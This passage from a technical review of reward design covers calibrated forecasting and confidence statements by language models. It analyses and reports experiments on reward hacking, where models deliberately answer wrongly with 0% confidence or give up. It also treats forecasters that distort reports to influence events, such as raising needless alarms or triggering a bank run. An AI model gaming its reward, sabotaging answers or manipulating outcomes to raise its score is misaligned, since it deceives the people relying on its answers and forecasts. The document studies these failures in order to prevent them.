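Extreme forecasts can have other causes. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn that training on outcomes can drive a model's forecasts towards 0% and 100% after enough passes through the data, and they suggest remedies such as stopping early. A model that sees the same question repeatedly can learn its answer, and its best forecast is then an extreme one. For this reason, Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once.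 But repetition isn't always harmful. Without the division, Bereket and Leskovec's model stayed calibrated on new genes after as many as 15 passes through its training data.

### Questions with more than two answers

Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with any number of possible outcomes. For outcome k, with honest probability q_k and reward spread σ_k, the target is

t_k ∝ q_k / σ_k,

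again ignoring the tiny constant. The target equals the honest forecast only if all the spreads are equal. If likelier outcomes have smaller spreads, the target is more extreme than the honest forecast, as in the yes/no case. But with several outcomes the distortion can take other forms. For honest probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and spreads of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the target is 32%, 29% and 39%, so the least likely outcome becomes the favourite.

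They also prove that subtracting the average is harmless, because it leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged. It only multiplies the update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of responses in a group, so a group of 16 gives 15/16. The proofs cover reports based on a fixed set of articles, but in the training runs each response ran its own searches, so the responses in a group could rest on different evidence.

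An experiment was therefore still necessary. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, on Brier and on logarithmic rewards, with and without the division. They then collected 3,188 forecasts from each version on new events:

| Training reward | Division | Brier reward | Log reward | Unusable forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | −0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
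| Brier | No | −0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | −0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | No | −0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The untrained model's Brier reward was −0.731 in the paper's main comparison, so training with the division made the forecasts worse.

Unusable forecasts explain part of the gap under the Brier reward. Each gets the worst possible score, −2 in the summed form used here, and 121 of them account for roughly half of the 0.09 difference. They can't explain the equally large gap under the logarithmic reward, because there the version without the division produced slightly more of them. Ye and colleagues also compared each pair on only the forecasts that both versions completed properly, and the versions without the division still scored significantly better. The share of questions where the top-ranked answer was right did not differ significantly. The division mainly hurt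 calibration, making reports too extreme. The paper's error bars reflect variation between questions but not between repeated training runs, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Recent calibration work has largely dropped the division. Neither *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* nor the five-score comparison that included Beta(2,8) used it in training.

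### Floors and clipped reports

Smaller details of the code, such as how programmers keep the logarithmic reward from reaching minus infinity, can also make a proper score improper.

In their logarithmic runs, Ye and colleagues set a floor of 0.001 on p, the probability given to the actual outcome, so the reward is ln max(p, 0.001). They prove that this reward is no longer proper. Suppose a model believes a dam has a 0.05% chance of failing. If the dam fails, reports of 0.05% and 0% both earn ln 0.001 because both are below the floor. If the dam holds, a report of 0% earns slightly more. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by reporting that failure is impossible.

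The incentive extends above the floor as well. At a belief of 0.2%, the honest report has an expected reward of −0.0144 and a report of 0% has −0.0138. Any risk below about 0.27%, or e times the floor, is worth rounding down to zero. (Ye and colleagues trained their main system on the Brier reward, which needs no floor.)

Clipping the report itself is safer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trains models to state confidence in their answers with a logarithmic reward, and describes clipping those confidences to between 0.1% and 99.9% before scoring. If the scorer uses the clipped number whether the answer is right or wrong, a model whose true confidence is 0.05% gets the same reward for any report from 0% to 0.1%. The score is still proper, because an honest report always maximizes the expected reward, but it is no longer strictly proper, because other reports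 can do equally well.

The reporting scale was a coarser limit in that system, because the model stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* proves that, under mild assumptions, the best report on such a scale is one of the two allowed values on either side of the true probability. For a 5% risk, those values are 0% and 10%, and under the clipped logarithmic reward 10% earns a higher average reward (−0.215) than 0% (−0.346).

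A designer can move the clipping point or avoid clipping. Raghu and colleagues clip at one in a million for the logarithmic score, and note that beta-family scores with positive parameters have a finite worst penalty without clipping.

Floors can matter even when the rewards at stake are tiny. *LLM eBay* (2026), a design for a marketplace in fine-tuned models that scores sellers' reports, gives a bound for scores with a cap on losses. If the cap raises the expected score by at most η for reports near the honest one, then honesty is within 2η of optimal. But a bound on nearby reports can miss the gain from jumping to a report of zero. Near a belief of 0.2%, the floor of 0.1% has no effect, so η is zero and honesty appears optimal, yet a report of 0% earns more. The gain is only 0.0006, but the forecaster earns it by reporting a one-in-500 risk as zero.

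Wrongly resolved questions, which Paleka and colleagues warned about, are still a reason to limit extreme reports. If 1% of outcomes have the wrong label, a dam with a true risk of 0.1% is labeled a failure about 1.1% of the time, and a strictly proper score rewards reporting that 1.1% instead of the true risk. Clipping keeps a few wrong labels from dominating the logarithmic score, but it doesn't recover the true risk, which would require knowing how often the labels are wrong.

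### When giving no forecast pays

Models sometimes produce no readable probability, and the designer has to decide what reward to give in those cases. If that reward is too high, a model can get a higher reward by not giving a probability than by giving one.

Most of the systems here penalize unreadable answers heavily. Turtel and colleagues gave them the lowest possible reward in training. Bereket and Leskovec did the same, giving them ln 0.01, the worst reward available to a model that must report a probability between 1% and 99%. Bani-Harouni and colleagues rescaled their rewards to run from −1 to 1 and gave badly formatted answers −3.

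For evaluation, however, Turtel and colleagues used a milder rule that gives a missing forecast a fixed loss of 0.25. This rule would also be safe in training if the reward were the plain Brier score. An honest forecaster with belief q expects to lose q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25, so skipping a forecast never has a lower expected loss than reporting honestly, and the two are equal only at q = 50%.

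Outcome weights remove this protection. With weights of 10 and 1, the best report on the dam, 34.5%, has an expected loss of 0.328, while giving no forecast has a loss of 0.25. Giving no forecast has the lower expected loss for every belief between about 3.4% and 74%, a range that includes the 9.1% threshold where the authorities most need a forecast.

Honest forms of emphasis can create the same loophole. If dam questions have a weight of 10 but the penalty for a missing forecast stays at 0.25, an honest forecast of 5% loses 0.475 on average, so the model does better by skipping the dam questions and answering the ones about film awards. Switching to the logarithmic reward without changing the 0.25 penalty can also make skipping the better choice, since an honest forecast of 10% then loses 0.325 on average.

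The simplest repair is to score a missing forecast as a report of 50%, using the same formula and weights as for any other report. Under a proper score, the model then can't expect to do better by omitting a forecast than by reporting its honest probability. If that probability is 50%, the two options score the same, and a somewhat larger loss for missing forecasts makes reporting the better choice.

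If the algorithm still divides by the spread of rewards, strict penalties for unreadable answers shift the target for readable reports. In the group of four forecasts above, replacing the 90% report with an unreadable answer that earns −1 makes the spread 0.39 if the event happens and 0.24 if it does not. The target then falls from 87% to 59%. The same model could therefore drift towards overconfidence or underconfidence depending on how often its answers are unreadable.

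## When the model also chooses the answer it is scored on

A model can escape a score by skipping the forecast, but a model that states confidence in its own answer can also make the outcome certain. The proof that honest reports earn the most reward assumes that q, the chance of a "yes", is fixed, which is reasonable for the dam. With verbalized confidence, "yes" means that the model's answer is correct, so the model can change q by choosing a different answer.

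If the Brier score of the stated confidence is the whole reward, a model whose answer has a 60% chance of being right does best to report 60%, for an expected reward of −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0%, its reward is 0, the highest available. Even an answer with a 95% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.0475, so every uncertain answer does worse than a deliberately wrong one. The logarithmic reward has the same flaw.

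Chee Heng Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. The model's stated confidence stays honest in the narrow sense, because a model that says 0% and is always wrong is perfectly calibrated, but its answers get worse. The model doesn't need to plan this. Graders usually mark "Unknown" as wrong, so a model that happens to write "Unknown" with 0% confidence gets a higher reward than one that tries to answer, and training makes that response more common.

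Agents that report their chance of finishing a task have the same opportunity. An agent trained only on the accuracy of those reports could earn the maximum reward by predicting failure at every step and then failing.

### Adding a reward for being right

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed the loophole by adding 1 point for a correct answer. Under their method, RLCR, a right answer with stated confidence p earns 1 − (1 − p)² and a wrong one earns −p². The extra point doesn't depend on p, so the honest confidence is still the best one to state. A model with a chance q of being right can then expect

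q − q(1 − q) = q².

The expected reward rises with q, so it is always higher for a better answer. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0 for a deliberate error.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so some questions left the model little to go on. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense:

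| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and removed most of the miscalibration there. On the other datasets, its calibration error was 0.21, half that of the model trained only on correctness but still large for anyone applying a threshold. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the calibration error on mathematics fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

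The second model in the table also closes the loophole. It learns to judge answers that already exist, so it can't improve its score by making them worse. This requires training and running two large models, and RLCR was slightly better calibrated using only one.

For yes/no forecasts about outside events, the extra point has no use, because the forecaster has no answer to improve.

### How much weight calibration can bear

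A developer building a medical assistant might want calibration to count for more than this. If the Brier term has a weight of k and a correct answer still earns 1 point, the best expected reward is

q − kq(1 − q) = (1 − k)q + kq².

The slope of the expected reward at q = 0 is 1 − k, so the reward rises over the whole range of q only if k is at most 1. RLCR has k = 1. With a larger k, the expected reward first drops below zero and returns to zero at q = 1 − 1/k. Below that point, the model gets a higher expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose. At k = 3, this happens whenever the chance of being right is below two thirds. For instance, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.72 = −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer gets 0. At k = 10, the threshold rises to 90%.

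The developer can still make medical questions count ten times as much as trivia by multiplying their whole reward, including the point for correctness, by ten. This ordinary question weight doesn't change the best answer or the best confidence.

Multiplying only the penalty for confident errors causes a different problem. If a wrong answer earns −10p² and a right one still earns 1 − (1 − p)², a better answer always has a higher expected reward, so the model gains nothing from sabotage. But the multiplier is an outcome weight, and it rewards the model for understating its confidence. A model with a 60% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating 13%.

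### Conditions for a reward that cannot be hacked

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid both problems. Let f(p) be the reward for a right answer at stated confidence p, and g(p) the reward for a wrong one. For smooth rewards, they prove that neither misreporting nor sabotage can raise the expected reward if and only if three conditions hold:

1. The slopes match: f′(p) = (1 − p)v(p) and g′(p) = −p v(p), for the same function v.
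2. v(p) is never negative.
3. At a confidence near 0%, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first two conditions again require propriety, and v is the same threshold weight as before. If v is positive everywhere, the model does strictly better by reporting its confidence honestly and making its best effort than by doing otherwise.

A forecaster of outside events doesn't need the third condition. The best expected reward is q f(q) + (1 − q) g(q). Its slope is f(q) − g(q), the gap between the rewards for being right and being wrong, because the first condition makes the terms containing f′ and g′ cancel. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, the gap is smallest at zero, so it is never negative if it isn't negative there.

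If the best expected reward falls anywhere as the chance of being right rises, a model can exploit this, because it can always lower its own chance of being right. For example, a model with a 20% chance could write gibberish half the time and honestly report 10%.

The theorem also implies that the reward for correctness must be at least as large as the penalty for stating 0% confidence in an answer that turns out to be right. That penalty is 1 under the Brier score but infinite under the logarithmic score, so no fixed reward for correctness is enough with the latter. With 1 point for correctness and an unweighted logarithmic term, a model can expect a higher score from sabotage when its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Tan and colleagues make a logarithmic reward safe by weighting the logarithmic term at about 0.19 and allowing no confidence below about 0.5%.

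A scoring rule that emphasizes high confidence needs a smaller bonus for correctness than one that emphasizes low confidence. Beta(8,2), the mirror image of Beta(2,8), concentrates on thresholds around 80%, and its penalty for stating 0% about a right answer is only 0.2, compared with 0.8 for Beta(2,8). With 1 point for correctness, a designer could multiply the Beta(8,2) penalty by five before sabotage increased the model's reward, but could multiply the Beta(2,8) penalty by only 1.25. A designer who mainly fears confident errors can therefore scale up the penalty a good deal.

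### Building safe rewards from users' thresholds

There is a more intuitive route to the same family of rewards. Imagine many users, each with a confidence target t, who give 1 point for a right answer and apply Kalai and co-authors' penalty of t/(1 − t) to a wrong one. The model states one confidence p, and software shows its answer only to users whose target is below p. If w(t) is the weight on users with target t, the total rewards are

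f(p) = ∫ w(t) dt and g(p) = −∫ w(t) t/(1 − t) dt, both taken from 0 to p.

At p = 0 nobody sees the answer, so both rewards are zero and the third condition holds. Tan and colleagues prove that every unhackable reward has this form, apart from constants that are at least as large for a right answer as for a wrong one.

Wu and colleagues had already found that one such average gives RLCR's reward exactly. They first rescaled each user's rule, in effect multiplying it by 1 − t, so that strict users don't dominate, and then weighted all targets equally. Without the rescaling, equal weights give p for a right answer and p + ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, a reward that Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. The penalty for a wrong answer stated at 95% is 0.90 under RLCR and 2.05 under the hybrid. Both rewards are safe from hacking, and they differ only in how much weight they give the strictest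 users.

Some developers may want a model to give up on weak guesses. Tan and colleagues suggest subtracting constants from a safe reward so that its best expected value is lowest at a chosen chance of being right. They describe that chance as the threshold for abstaining. The actual threshold is higher, because the model can compare answering with giving up altogether. If RLCR's reward is shifted so that its low point is at 25%, the model earns a higher expected reward by giving up whenever its chance of being right is below 50%.

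### Hacking in practice

Damani and colleagues had tried some hackable rewards but hadn't shown hacking on practical datasets, which Tan and colleagues did. They trained three small models on HotpotQA, a modified HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, and two sets of math problems, BigMath and DeepMath. They left out GRPO's division, so the hidden outcome weights it creates can't explain the results.

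The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5, a 3-billion-parameter model. In the modified HotpotQA, "easy" questions keep both relevant paragraphs, "medium" ones keep one and "hard" ones keep neither.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | Modified, easy | Modified, medium | Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4% | 42.4% | 65.7% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 66.8% | 40.6% | 65.0% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
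| Correctness + 0.19 × log | 66.6% | 43.3% | 65.4% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 67.1% | 0.0% | 65.1% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log | 63.4% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first three rewards are safe at the confidences the model could state, and accuracy under them is similar. With the Brier score alone, the model stopped answering correctly on all the datasets. When the Brier term was doubled, accuracy collapsed on DeepMath. On the modified HotpotQA, it fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The theory predicts this difference because sabotage raises the expected reward only when the model is unsure.

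To illustrate the selection, Tan and colleagues picked three questions and showed eight responses to each from the end of that last training run. On the first, the model named a production company all eight times, with 60% or 70% confidence. On the second, it gave an answer twice, at 60% and 70%, and otherwise wrote phrases such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence. On the third, it gave up every time. When the Brier term is doubled, answering raises the expected reward only if the chance of being right is above 50%, so these choices fit the incentive well.

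A team could easily miss this because the hacked model's calibration improves so much. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered 27.9% of the modified HotpotQA questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.53. After training with the doubled Brier term, it answered 28.6% correctly, with a calibration error of 0.04. The shortfall in accuracy becomes clear only by comparison with training on correctness alone, which reached 42.0%. The hacked model even had a lower calibration error than the RLCR model (0.04 against 0.06), and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better. Tan and colleagues also report the average RLCR reward, which combines accuracy and calibration, and the hacked model scored lower on it (0.168 against 0.213).

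The incentive doesn't always lead to hacking. Doubling the Brier term hardly affected accuracy on BigMath, even on the hardest third of the problems, where the model was right about 32% of the time. Gemma 4, a small Google model, kept its accuracy on the modified HotpotQA with the unweighted logarithmic term, but gave up with the doubled Brier term. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model showed no hacking on DeepMath with either reward, but its results are hard to interpret because some comparison models failed to follow the answer format more than half the time. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether a model finds the loophole.

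It is also debatable how much of this behaviour is bad. When both relevant paragraphs are missing, many users would prefer "not enough information" to a guess, and the grader marks that response wrong only because the dataset has no such answer. That doesn't justify the behaviour on the easy questions, where the model had everything it needed, or on DeepMath, where it gave up on problems it could have learned to solve.

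### Safe rewards can still discourage effort

An unhackable reward guarantees that a better answer earns more on average, but the difference can be tiny. Under RLCR, an attempt with a 10% chance of success earns an average of 0.01 more than giving up, compared with 0.1 more under a reward for correctness alone.

This may explain a result with Qwen 3. Before training, it abstained on 27% of the hard questions in the modified HotpotQA, as judged by another language model. Training on correctness alone cut this to 6%, while RLCR, which gave the model only a weak reason to guess more often, lowered it only to 25%. Accuracy on those questions was 21.3% after training on correctness alone and 18.9% after RLCR.

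Tan and colleagues also compared safe rewards that penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. They arranged eight of them on a spectrum, from correctness alone, which doesn't penalize overconfidence at all, to the Brier-log hybrid, which penalizes it heavily. Moving along the spectrum corresponds to shifting the threshold weight for forecasts from low probabilities to high ones. The table shows four of them, with penalties for a model that has a 70% chance of being right. The last two columns give results for Qwen 2.5.

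| Reward | Penalty for stating 90% | Penalty for stating 50% | Confidence minus accuracy, BigMath | Accuracy, DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | +31.7 points | 42.4% |
| "Overconfidence-1000" | 0.004 | 0.006 | +18.3 points | 42.0% |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 | +2.4 points | 40.6% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | +0.5 points | 26.4% |

Models trained with rewards nearer the hybrid end tended to be less overconfident. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model unsure of its own chance of being right has a reason to lean towards the error with the smaller penalty. That can't be the full explanation, because under any proper score such a model does best by reporting the average of the chances it considers possible. Unfinished training is a more plausible explanation. These models started out overconfident, and the "Overconfidence-1000" reward gives them very little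 reason to change, since its penalty for claiming 90% instead of 70% is a tenth of the penalty under RLCR.

The drop in accuracy on DeepMath shows that strong emphasis can hurt performance even when it is honest and unhackable. Tan and colleagues attribute the drop to heavy penalties, which favour low-confidence responses early in training. Those responses are less likely to be right, so the model has fewer correct solutions to learn from.

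Their results don't include error bars for repeated training runs. They also replaced several runs in which the stated confidence stuck near 10%, apparently because the model was answering on a scale of 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100. Small differences between neighbouring rewards are therefore weak evidence, but a fall from 42% to zero is large enough to take seriously.

### Calibration after training for agreement

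*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) might look like further evidence of this kind of hacking. It studies sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Sahoo trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging. Expressing certainty earned up to 0.5 more.

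Sahoo then tested the model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Its calibration error was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the untrained model and 0.099 for one trained on correct trivia answers. A difference of 0.006 or more from the untrained model would arise by chance about 38% of the time. Sahoo thinks more training might lead to the "collapse" in the title, but the experiment didn't reach it. The model may have resisted the training, since it corrected the planted error in two of three prompts sampled before training began.

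Even a large effect wouldn't have shown a model exploiting a calibration reward, because the training had none. The model earned points for wrong answers, so any loss of calibration would have been a side effect. Sahoo measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the four answer options, not from its stated confidence, and a model could learn to sound certain without changing those probabilities much. The results after Sahoo's post-training correction don't suggest exploitation either. Refitting the probabilities on 200 questions reduced the agreeable model's error to 0.042, below the 0.060 that the untrained model reached with the same refitting.

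### Forecasts that change the event

Forecasters of outside events can also gain some control over the outcome if people act on their forecasts. For example, lowering the water behind a dam changes the chance that it fails, while evacuating the valley below does not. Suppose engineers drain the reservoir whenever the forecast is above 9.1%, and draining cuts the chance of failure to 1%. A forecaster that believes the full dam has a 5% chance of failing expects a Brier reward of −0.0475 if it reports 5%. If it reports 9.2% instead, the engineers drain the reservoir and the expected reward rises to −0.017, so the forecaster does better by raising a needless alarm, even though the score is proper.

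If the dam has a 12% chance of failing when the reservoir is full, no honest report exists. A report of 12% leads to draining, which lowers the true chance to 1%, and a report of 1% leaves the reservoir full, so the true chance is 12%.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied such cases in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*. They call a report a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes once the report has had its effect, and they show that the report with the highest expected score is generally not a fixed point. To see why, let a(p) be the chance of the event after a report of p, and suppose it changes smoothly. The slope of the expected reward is

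(a(p) − p) v(p) + a′(p) [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

The first term encourages a truthful report. The second rewards the forecaster for changing the event's probability, in proportion to the gap between the forecaster's reward if the event happens and its reward if it doesn't. The same gap determines whether a model that writes its own answers gains from sabotage.

Suppose engineers lower the water further the higher the forecast is, so that the chance of failure is 30% minus half the forecast. The fixed point, where the forecast equals the chance of failure, is 20%. Under the Brier score the best report is 27.5%, which makes the true chance about 16%.

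RLCR's remedy would be dangerous here. A bonus for "yes" outcomes gives a model an incentive to make its answers right, but it would also give a dam forecaster an incentive to favor the dam's failure.

For yes/no events, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable score can bring the best report as close to a fixed point as the designer likes, if the report's influence is bounded. The threshold weight has to be large compared with the gap. For the dam, the designer can use a weight that shrinks exponentially as the probability rises, with a score under which the forecaster always earns more if the dam holds. If the weight is about 90 times as large at 5% as at 50%, the error in the example falls from 11 percentage points to 5. A score that rewards honesty and emphasizes low probabilities can therefore also limit the incentive to influence events. This approach doesn't work if the engineers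 act at a sharp threshold, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no score can give the same guarantee when there are more than two outcomes.

Some events have several fixed points. If a forecast of 10% keeps a bank's depositors calm and a forecast of 97% starts a run, either forecast could be accurate once made. The Brier reward is −0.09 for the first and −0.03 for the second, so a forecaster that took its influence into account would get a higher reward by starting the run.

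Training on questions that have already resolved, as Turtel and colleagues did, gives a model no practice at influencing outcomes, because a forecast can't change a past event. Training on live questions, as in *FutureWorld*, could reward influence if people acted on the forecasts before the questions resolved. A developer can prevent this by keeping training forecasts private until the outcome is known.
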